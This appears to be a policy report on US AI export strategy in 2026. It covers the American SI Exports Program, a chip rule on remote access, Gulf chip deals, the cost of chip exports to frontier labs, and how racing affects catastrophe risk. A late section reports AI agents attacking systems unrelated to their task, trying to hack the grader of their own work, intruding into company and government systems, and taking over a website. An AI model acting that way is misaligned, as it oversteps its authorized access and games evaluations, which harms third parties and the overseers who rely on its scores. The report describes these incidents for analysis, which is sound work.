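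The program has moved slowly. The order gave Commerce 90 days to set it up, but Commerce didn't open applications until April 1, 2026, more than eight months after the order. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion". By the June 30 deadline, companies had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). Commerce had intended to decide within 60 days of finding an application complete. It named the first 33 consortia on November 16, nearly 16 months after the order.

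The 33 consortia have only 19 anchor companies because some companies lead several. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* lists Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among the anchors. Commerce also set November 30 as the opening date for "on-demand" consortia, which form around a particular foreign deal and need to supply only the layers it requires.

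By then the program had a new name, the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which replaces "artificial intelligence" in official documents under Executive Order 14434. The new term applies to every kind of AI, so the "SI technology stack" now officially includes things like an app that gives farmers planting advice. The change is therefore not evidence that the government thinks superintelligence has arrived.

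If a newly chosen consortium delivers in two years, its customer will start using the system in late 2028, after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher but well before the Metaculus date for general AI. On-demand deals, which use existing data centers, could be ready much sooner, so they are more useful than the full packages if timelines are short.

### The chip rule of November 2026

While one part of the Commerce Department was choosing exporters, another was preparing to restrict some of what they could sell. A Chinese company needed a license to receive advanced American chips, but it could rent access over the internet to the same chips in a Malaysian data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes this gap in the chip controls.

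The rule requires a license for chips going to any data center in the world that the exporter knows will supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also covers foreign subsidiaries of such companies. A data center that takes on a large Chinese customer after it has received its chips needs a license too. Data centers that already had such customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get one.

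Officials define a large amount as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

TPP of one H100 = 990 × 16 = 15,840

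12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 758

The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer and faster B200s. Including the length of the numbers makes the measure harder to game. An H100 can do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but each counts half as much, so the total stays the same.

Large AI data centers hold many times more than 750 chips, but a data center at this threshold could still repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, a model from late 2024, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that the run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on similar chips.

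The limit applies to each data center, or to a group of data centers that share work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without needing a license. Those chips would be more useful for running thousands of copies of a finished model than for training one very large model, which requires chips to work closely together. The rule therefore protects better against a rival that wants to train frontier models than against one that already has a good model and wants to deploy it.

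Commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, are exempt. Customers can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model, so this exemption depends on data center operators knowing how the chips are being used.

A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Commerce considers the risk of diversion to rivals unusually high there. Companies headquartered in the United States can still send chips to their own operations in these countries if the exporters report the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the UAE need licenses unless the deal involves only preapproved entities.

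The rule also makes it harder for some foreign chip designers to get advanced chips made. Holland & Knight expects it to immediately disrupt designers in Israel, a close American ally, unless the bureau has already approved them.

Finally, the rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement and its control on model weights. The administration has since moved back toward controlling chips in third countries, but it targets Chinese customers and risky destinations, whereas the previous administration's controls covered almost the whole world.

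### Where the aims collide

The sharpest conflict between the two aims so far came in June 2026, when the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Companies were still preparing their applications to the export program, and critics said the restriction undercut the program.

They had a point, because the risk of losing access can decide which system a foreign government buys. Suppose a package with the best American model is worth 100 to a buyer, and a slightly weaker Chinese open-weight system that the buyer can keep is worth 85. If losing the American model would cut the package's value to 40, and q is the chance of losing it, the two offers are equal when:

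100(1 − q) + 40q = 85, so q = 0.25

A buyer who sees more than a 25 percent chance of losing access should choose the Chinese system, even though the American one is better. If the supplier guaranteed an older American model as a replacement, and this kept the package's value at 80, the buyer would accept a risk of up to 75 percent. The numbers are invented, but Washington might reduce the conflict in a similar way, by keeping the power to withhold its newest models while promising never to take away the older ones.

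Frontier-first officials have good reason to want that power, since it can give defenders time to repair their systems. But using it does much more damage to a government that has just asked the world to build on American AI.

The chip rule creates a similar problem in Southeast Asia. The export program favors markets where buyers are choosing between American and Chinese suppliers, such as Malaysia, which courts investment from both countries. A Malaysian telephone company that wants to own its data center now needs a license for the chips, while an American cloud company can build one there without a license. The Malaysian firm could rent from the American one, but then it would depend even more on a foreign supplier. If it values independence, the rule makes a Chinese offer more attractive. But exempting Malaysia and Singapore from the rule would keep a reported smuggling route open.

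Policy toward China itself is harder to reconcile with the rule. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began judging applications to sell chips like the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so 750 H200s are enough to reach the limit for remote access.

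A Chinese company that wants to use a thousand H200s now faces a case-by-case license decision whether it buys them for Shanghai or rents them in Malaysia. The two rules are consistent in that sense, and the November rule removed an obvious way around the first. But renting is safer for the United States than selling, because a data center's operator can cut off a customer, while nobody can recall a chip from Shanghai. Krishnan's argument for selling to China, that each sale takes revenue from Huawei, also applies to rented chips. If officials approve the sales and refuse the rentals, they will take a greater risk for the same benefit.

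### A hedge or two plans?

The administration presents its two aims as parts of one policy. Executive Order 14320 says the United States must lead in frontier AI and also get American technology adopted worldwide, to strengthen its alliances and secure its dominance. In *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, argued that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) similarly defends the chip rule as a way to promote worldwide adoption for legitimate business while protecting national security.

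This description fits chips reasonably well. The government sells freely in many places, requires licenses where it fears diversion and scrutinizes Chinese customers most closely. The exception for American companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil serves both aims, since it wins those companies foreign business and lets them keep the chips. In the same month as the rule, Commerce agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to its announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). A government hedging between fast and slow AI progress might well choose this mix of sales and restrictions.

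It is less clear that anyone chose this hedge. A press release from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Commerce issued it within about a day of naming the 33 consortia. Officials may have coordinated the two announcements, or exporters may have learned which countries needed new licenses just as the government began to promote their packages there. The policy has also changed direction often. Washington lifted its chip restrictions on the UAE in July 2026, and according to Holland & Knight, it had new license requirements for the country by November. The government hasn't tied any of these moves to a forecast, even though a hedge can shift as evidence about AI changes. Neither the Action Plan nor the order estimates how likely a fast takeoff is, so neither gives officials a basis for deciding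 how much to spend on each aim.

Critics outside government say the export half lacks a strategy of its own. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in June that the administration should run the program as economic statecraft, not as a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The value of the whole adoption-first effort depends partly on how many deals happen because of government support. If the government supports ten deals and eight would have happened without it, each of the two it gains costs five times the average cost per supported deal.

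The first results lend the criticism some support. Microsoft and IBM already sell all over the world, and companies of that size are the least likely to need the government to introduce them to foreign officials. Commerce will put any package on the menu if it finds the package to be in the national interest, whether or not the consortium needs help. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report, cites the Wall Street Journal as saying that the administration also plans a list of more than 25 "AI National Champions", possibly including other large companies such as Nvidia and Amazon.

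The program's rules allow officials to use it for foreign policy. They could reserve loans and diplomatic help for contests with Chinese suppliers, which the call for proposals already treats as the strongest cases. In March, Commerce described on-demand consortia as a response to opportunities that the program itself identifies, so officials could also use this route to pick countries where American influence is at stake. If companies bring the deals instead, the route will probably attract sales that were close to completion anyway. Nobody can judge whether the program serves foreign policy until Commerce publishes which deals it has supported and what the competing offers were.

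The policy on models is the clearest case of two unreconciled plans. For chips, an exporter can read the rule, compare a customer's needs with the 12 million TPP limit and apply for a license. Under the June restriction, buyers of Claude Fable 5 had no comparable way to plan. Under the program's rules, a place on the menu guarantees neither a license nor any other federal help, so the consortium and its customer carry the risk. A foreign health ministry can therefore choose an American model from the U.S. government's menu without knowing whether that government will let it keep using the model.

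## What exporting AI chips to allies costs the frontier

A foreign ministry that buys an American model needs chips to run it. When factories can't make as many advanced chips as customers want, a chip that goes to a data center in Abu Dhabi is one that a laboratory in Texas can't use to train its next model. The opportunity cost of the export is the value of the chip's best alternative use. It can be close to zero or close to the whole value of the chip, depending on who uses the chip abroad and whether the laboratory had the electricity to run it at home.

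### Location, ownership, use and purpose

People arguing about "chips in the Gulf" often fail to distinguish where a chip is, who owns it, who uses it, and whether it trains new models or runs finished ones.

How much computing power the frontier loses when chips are exported depends most on who uses them. If OpenAI serves some of its existing customers from Abu Dhabi, it can free up chips in the United States for research, and the frontier loses almost nothing. If an Emirati company uses the same chips for its own model, American developers lose all of them.

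Location matters more for security. *The AI Export Dilemma*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in the last months of the Biden administration, makes the case for keeping the most important data centers at home. A host government with physical access could more easily steal model weights and training data. If it believed a breakthrough was close, it might even seize a data center, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. That danger is greatest if AI advances quickly, which is also when the chips would be worth most.

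In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) prefer subsidiaries of American firms, or joint ventures with them, to sole control by a Gulf company, because Washington can hold an American owner responsible. They admit that American firms see only part of what their customers do with the chips.

The use of exported chips matters because a large cluster used for training could create a new competitor at the frontier, while running finished models abroad wins customers without creating one. But the owner of a large cluster can switch it between training and running models after delivery.

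AI chips exported to Saudi Arabia can still be under an American company's control. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, plans to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh for both training and inference, according to Amwal's Arabic news report *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*.

### How long a missing chip delays a laboratory

A simple formula turns lost chips into lost time. Let a developer's compute grow g times a year, and let exports take a share s of what it would otherwise have had. The developer then reaches any given amount of compute later by:

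delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g)

| Share of compute lost | Compute grows 5 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 24 days | 42 days | 95 days |
| 30 percent | 81 days | 142 days | 321 days |

This illustration uses assumed growth rates. If a developer's compute grows fivefold a year and is always 10 percent short, the developer is always 24 days late, so the delay doesn't accumulate. The delay lengthens if the lost share rises or compute growth slows.

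The formula also treats chips as the only source of progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year while compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and losing 10 percent of compute delays the frontier by about 14 days. The delay may be longer, because researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

If AI progresses slowly, a delay of three or four weeks hardly matters to a government. But if the United States leads China by four months, 24 days is a fifth of the lead and 81 days is two-thirds of it. The loss would matter most just before AI began to speed up AI research, when a lead of months might grow into one of years. During a software intelligence explosion, the formula stops being useful because progress no longer depends on new chips arriving. A laboratory with 10 percent fewer chips would run about 10 percent fewer AI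 researchers throughout the explosion, and further deliveries might come too late to help.

An export order rarely reduces just one laboratory's chip supply. If Nvidia sold 5 million comparable chips in a year and exported 500,000, each domestic buyer would lose 10 percent only if they all wanted more chips and shared the loss equally. A developer with a firm contract might lose nothing while a smaller one waited months.

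### The UAE agreement on paper and on the ground

The largest test is the agreement that President Trump announced in the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. According to press reports, 20 percent of the chips would go to G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls, and the rest to American companies with data centers in the UAE. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the UAE agreed in return to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers for Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

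Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged such deals by the number of chips, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. They considered tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build frontier-scale data centers. If one company had more than a million by 2027, that could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

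They count one of Nvidia's GB200 chips as about 2.5 H100s. The table applies that ratio to all Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200. To estimate how many chips 200 megawatts can power, it scales up from a Saudi order of about 6,000 chips for 14 megawatts.

| Quantity | H100 equivalents | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| The 35,000 Blackwell chips that Washington approved for Gulf companies in November 2025 | About 90,000 | Close to manageable |
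| The campus's first 200 megawatts, filled with Blackwell chips | About 210,000 | Between the lower two levels |
| G42's reported 20 percent, over two years | 500,000 | On track for frontier scale |
| All 500,000 chips, in one year | 1.25 million | Above the top level, but divided among several companies |

So the agreement as reported could give G42 alone a frontier-scale cluster, while the 2025 approvals could not. The scale used here dates from when the world's largest AI data center reportedly had about 200,000 H100s. Developers have since built much larger ones, so a cluster with the same number of chips is now further behind the frontier.

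Deliveries have been modest. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May 2026 that a first batch of chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE as nation commits to tech growth* (2026). On July 10 the Commerce Department let G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without individual licenses. Other Emirati buyers still needed individual licenses, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Because the November 2026 rule makes an exception for preapproved entities, it may continue the July arrangement more than reverse it.

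The approved companies still need chips, finished buildings and power, but American permission is no longer their main limit, at least until April 2027, when the status of G42 and Core42 expires. The campus's first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI and other partners for $30 billion. In August an executive of Khazna, which is building the data centers, said workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment inside. He expected to hand over capacity in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026).

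That account comes from the builder, and 200 megawatts is only 4 percent of the planned campus. In late October, an adviser on economic strategy wrote in The National (*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026) that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed. The later phases were still only planned.

War has also changed the plan. A month after Iran struck Gulf data centers in March 2026, its armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the government was revising it. The later phases would probably be spread across many sites in the country, some of them underground. This would make the project worse for large training runs and so less likely to become a rival frontier cluster, but it would still take just as many chips away from other buyers.

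Saudi Arabia is still far from the 600,000 chips that its state-backed company Humain planned to install. By September 2026, Humain was running systems from the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD for customers, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain's October agreement with Nvidia covers about 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts. The companies have yet to sign final agreements for most of these chips, which would arrive from mid-2027. Even if each chip did the work of ten H100s, the order would equal about 270,000 H100s, well below the 400,000 that worried Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy.

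### Chips or electricity?

Supporters of exports can answer that a laboratory loses nothing when a chip it could not have powered is exported. A laboratory can use only as many of its chips as it has the electricity to run.

Suppose a laboratory could buy 1 million chips, and exports reduce that to 900,000. If it has enough power for only 800,000, it can still run as many chips as before. If it has power for 950,000, it can run 50,000 fewer, and if it has power for all 1 million, it can run 100,000 fewer. The same export deal can therefore affect developers differently, depending on how much power they have.

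The best direct evidence of idle chips comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said on a podcast in autumn 2025 that his problem was a lack of powered buildings to put chips in, not the supply of chips. His comment is a year old and describes only one company. Egan had also warned a few months earlier that permits and regulation threatened to limit the energy available for American data centers.

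The National's article claims more broadly that electricity is replacing chips as the bottleneck. It cites about 2,300 gigawatts of projects waiting for a connection to the American grid. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the queue consists mostly of power plants and batteries, and developers never build many of the projects in it. The article also cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that by 2030 data centers worldwide could need over 250 gigawatts more than grids can supply. That forecast doesn't show whether chips sit unused now.

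Developers can sometimes avoid the queue by reusing an industrial site, as xAI did for Colossus, or by installing their own generators. In those cases, a power shortage makes it more expensive, but not impossible, to use a chip at home.

The UAE doesn't have spare electricity either. Its data centers used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025. A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, and the full campus would use about 44, a quarter of what the whole country consumes. State companies are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centers, and a solar plant with 5.2 gigawatts of panels and enough batteries to supply 1 gigawatt day and night from 2027. The UAE's advantage is speed, because state-backed bodies plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together.

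On this evidence, electricity clearly limits where American companies can build next, but nobody has published a good count of chips sitting idle for lack of it. Long waits for grid connections are therefore not enough to conclude that chip exports take no usable computing power from the frontier.

A laboratory with a fixed supply of electricity gains most from the newest chips, which do more work per watt. Even during a power shortage, exporting the newest generation could therefore slow the laboratory down, while exporting older chips would have little effect.

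### Foreign money and American tenants

Gulf governments bring capital as well as customers. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that regional funds are discussing investing in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, the whole round would pay for two-thirds of a gigawatt to one gigawatt of data centers.

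However, investment in OpenAI adds to the frontier only if the company could not have raised the money elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that headline investment promises often include projects that were already under way. The UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States may include such projects too.

Money also relieves a shortage of power faster than a shortage of chips. Generators and substations can be built within a few years, but a chip factory takes longer. If chips are scarce this year, more money mostly raises their price. Chips from new factories may arrive in time if transformative AI comes in the 2030s, but probably not if it comes in 2028.

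American companies would use much of the exported capacity themselves. Under the reported terms they would get 400,000 of the UAE's 500,000 chips a year. In the Saudi agreement, 50 of the 84 megawatts would go to an unnamed American client. How much this reduces the cost depends on what the companies do with the chips:

- If all 400,000 take over work that would otherwise occupy chips at home, American developers lose only G42's 100,000.
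- If half of the 400,000 serve new customers in the region instead, American developers have 300,000 fewer chips for their existing work, though they earn revenue from 200,000 of them.

Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the first phase, once finished, could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. That suggests a lot of new local demand. An adoption-first government would count that demand as a success, while a frontier-first government would ask how much research the revenue paid for.

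### What a refusal would cost

Washington also has to consider that an ally denied chips may turn to China. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Saudi Arabia, facing American limits on chips, expanded joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, the developer now called Z.ai. Refusing chips to a rich country can therefore lead it to fund a competitor. Emirati sources also said that Beijing cited the slow licensing of Microsoft's partnership with G42 as proof that Americans were unreliable.

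China's shortage of advanced chips limits this threat. In late 2024 the Carnegie Endowment thought Beijing was unlikely to export many, though it warned that forecasts of Chinese production were very uncertain. China could more easily offer data centers that run trained models, because inference may need fewer of the best chips. So the United States risks losing customers if it refuses to supply ordinary inference capacity, but a country that wants a frontier training cluster still can't buy one elsewhere.

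The answer also depends on the timeline. *The AI Export Dilemma* divides American strategists into supporters of control, diffusion and leverage. Supporters of control would keep the best AI within a small group of allies, and they often expect abrupt breakthroughs within a few years. Supporters of diffusion sometimes expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and fear losing markets to foreign suppliers. They point to American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped rival space industries grow.

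Leverage means selling chips in return for concessions, and the best example is Washington's treatment of the UAE. The concessions have changed since 2025, when Washington's main demands concerned China and investment. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment to the UAE*, reports that the government justified the July decision to ease exports partly by the UAE's role in the war against Iran.

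That had little to do with a forecast of AI progress, though it may have been a good bargain for American foreign policy. Critics also see a conflict of interest. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the adviser who controls G42, along with other investors, agreed in January 2025 to invest $500 million in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House denies any conflict.

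### Conditions that change the trade-off

The most direct way to protect American laboratories is to let them buy chips first. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, would have required sellers to certify, before exporting advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern", that they had offered the chips to American customers first. Congress left the measure out of the final bill that December. Because the act focused on countries of concern, it would have done little about most sales to allies, but Congress could extend the same principle to them.

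Under a right of first refusal, officials don't need to know whether chips or power is scarcer. American developers who have power will buy the chips, and if they lack electricity, they will turn down the offer and the export can go ahead. But a rich company might order chips it can't use yet, to guard against a later shortage or to keep them from a competitor. Requiring buyers to show they have a powered site ready would reduce this hoarding. Foreign customers would still face uncertain delivery dates, which could spoil the export packages Washington is trying to sell.

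Egan proposes that the United States and its closest allies keep the most powerful training clusters, while other partners get "subfrontier" compute and help with applications. She suggests putting frontier clusters in Australia and Britain if energy and permits hold back construction in the United States. Building there would relieve a power shortage, though not a chip shortage, with less risk of theft or seizure than building in the Gulf.

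The dividing line would also have to move every year. Under the Biden administration's repealed Diffusion Rule, a foreign company with strong security could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that this many chips would put the company about 12 months behind the frontier. A year's lag is reassuring if AI improves gradually, but less so if rivals can steal better models and run them on those chips.

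Under the July decision, G42 and Core42 will lose their access in April 2027 unless they become American companies or get renewed approval. EnterpriseAM reports that export control experts had never seen such a requirement and didn't know how a company could satisfy it. Registering in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake. Emirati officials have indicated that they plan for American investors to own most of G42.

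Such a sale would give Washington more authority over G42 without moving any chips. An Emirati bank that rents compute from G42 would use as much as before, so the sale would free no compute for American laboratories. The UAE would give up some of its claim to be an independent AI power. If it expects a long timeline, it might accept a few years of slower chip deliveries to keep that claim.

Security rules can make exported chips safer even when they don't reduce what the frontier loses by exporting them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would require large buyers to end financial ties with Chinese and Russian entities, protect their data centers to a federal standard, report where the chips are and ask permission before moving them. They would bar Chinese customers from training advanced models remotely but let them use foreign cloud services for ordinary work, to keep those customers dependent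 on the services. The November rule requires exporters to keep records of a foreign data center's checks on who owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The main threat behind the conditions on chip exports is that the United States will stop selling replacements. AI chips last three to five years, so a buyer that breaks the rules will eventually run short. Over a 15-year timeline, this gives the United States influence through several generations of chips. If transformative AI arrives in two years, the buyer's existing chips will still be working, so a cutoff would come too late to matter.

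## How each strategy changes the risk of catastrophe

A buyer whose chips keep working after a cutoff can also keep running dangerous models on them, so export policy affects safety as well as competition. The break-even model used a single number for catastrophe, but a government faces at least four dangers, and a strategy can reduce one while increasing another.

An AI system could escape its developers' control and pursue goals nobody gave it. People could use AI to design biological weapons or break into computer networks. The United States and China could go to war over AI. And a company, a government or a few officials could use the most advanced systems to gain power that courts, voters and rivals could no longer check.

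The table compares each strategy with leaving AI to ordinary commercial competition and prioritizing neither aim. The ratings are judgments, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Risk | Frontier-first, fast world | Frontier-first, slow world | Adoption-first, fast world | Adoption-first, slow world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Raises it greatly, unless the leader spends its lead on safety | Raises it slightly | Uncertain | Lowers it |
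| Misuse | Lowers it while the best models stay secure | Lowers it slightly | Raises it greatly | Raises it slightly |
| War between great powers | Raises it greatly | Raises it slightly | Raises it slightly | Lowers it slightly |
| Concentration of power | Raises it greatly | Raises it slightly | Little effect | Lowers it, if buyers can switch suppliers |

### Trading safety for speed

Developers have most reason to skip precautions when being first is worth a great deal. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, study this with a simple game. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability, between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down:

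score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If its safety level is 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

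Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. That choice depends on what the teams know, so Armstrong and colleagues derive the chance of disaster for three cases. The next table applies their formulas to teams with a maximum capability of 1.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
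|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 25 percent | 70 percent | 0 percent | 40 percent |
| Only its own capability | 50 percent | 75 percent | 33 percent | 58 percent |
| Every team's capability | 52 percent | 75 percent | 30 percent | 54 percent |

Extra teams raise the risk in every row, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to beat many others than to beat one.

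Knowledge also raises the risk, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut precautions. Governments can't keep all the teams ignorant of each other's capabilities and their own. Because of public benchmarks and spying, the last row is the most realistic case, and in that case the risk depends on how close the race is.

Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. The second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can afford:

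safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. A lead of 0.8 reduces it to 20 percent. This supports part of the frontier-first case, because a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But policies that increase the lead may also increase enmity. If chip controls increase the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and raise enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

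The game-theoretic model assumes that the race ends when the first AI appears, which fits a fast takeoff better than a slow one. When progress is gradual, being first is less of an advantage, and developers get many chances to correct mistakes because each system is only a little better than the last. In that case, a frontier-first strategy raises the risk of losing control only slightly.

The result also depends on who a disaster would harm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster affects every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, assumes instead that the risk falls on the developer who ignored safety, which gives that developer its own reason to be careful. This second assumption fits a faulty product better than an AI that nobody can control.

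A frontier-first government can still regulate its own labs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes two priorities of those who want to race: avoiding rules that slow their own development, and slowing their competitors. A government could pursue only the second and use the time it gains to make its own labs' systems safer.

### Spending a lead on safety

The time that safety takes depends on the measures. Scott Alexander gives a low estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considers laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make the largest developers publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. He estimates that testing would cost a company like OpenAI about $25 million a year, while training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion. People at the labs told him that staff, complexity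 and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent of training costs. He adds another 1 percent for outside audits and checks on where chips are.

Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times China's compute and that this is worth one to two years. A 2 percent increase in training costs then takes up only a small part of the lead:

time lost = (1 to 2 years) × log(1.02) / log(10) ≈ 3 to 6 days

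He also considers the possibility that his estimate is off by a factor of ten and that there are ten such rules. Ten increases of 10 percent would multiply training costs by 2.6, which on the same scale would shorten the American lead by 5 to 10 months. Selling advanced chips to China could shorten it even more. According to a calculation he cites, large sales would reduce the American advantage in new compute from at least tenfold to about twofold, a loss of 8 to 17 months. An official who wants to protect the lead therefore has more reason to block those sales than to reject safety rules.

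His estimate covers tests and paperwork but largely leaves out what happens when a test finds a problem, which might force developers to delay a model for months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Developers would use the time for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

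The measured lead is too short for a year-long pause. If the United States is eight months ahead and its labs stop for twelve, it ends up four months behind. A government that wants a pause that long has to widen the lead first or get its rivals to slow down too. Amodei's plan includes both. He proposes coordination with China, but according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also keep the chip controls and act against theft and distillation, so that China doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

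A single lab also can't easily use a national lead to improve safety, because its closest competitors are often American. If Anthropic spent eight more months on a model because China was eight months behind, OpenAI or Google could pass it within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that each new capability can help justify more funding. The labs therefore need common rules to use a national lead for safety, which is why Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

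### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Amodei saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous AI. He changed his mind in 2026, partly because AI was speeding up its own development and partly because of an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

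The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, though nobody has tested this forecast. The incident was not unique. Prothom Alo reports that Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during security tests, that Anthropic later disclosed another intrusion, and that OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents.

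The labs responded by slowing some of their work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported another pause, after OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Two weeks is longer than Alexander's three to six days but short compared with the American lead. The pauses show that a leading lab will sometimes give up speed for safety, at least after an embarrassing failure.

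These incidents are stronger evidence against an unregulated frontier-first strategy than against exports. The agents belonged to the leading labs, and some were taking part in the labs' own tests, so selling fewer chips or models abroad would not have prevented the attacks. The attempt to hack the grader suggests that the agents were trying to get a good score by means their developers had not authorized, and the incidents don't show that they were seeking power. The same behavior could still be disastrous in a more capable system.

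### When more people have the technology

An adoption-first strategy gives more people access to powerful systems, but some exports are easier to undo than others. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, add safeguards and close accounts. Someone who owns chips can run any model they can get, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

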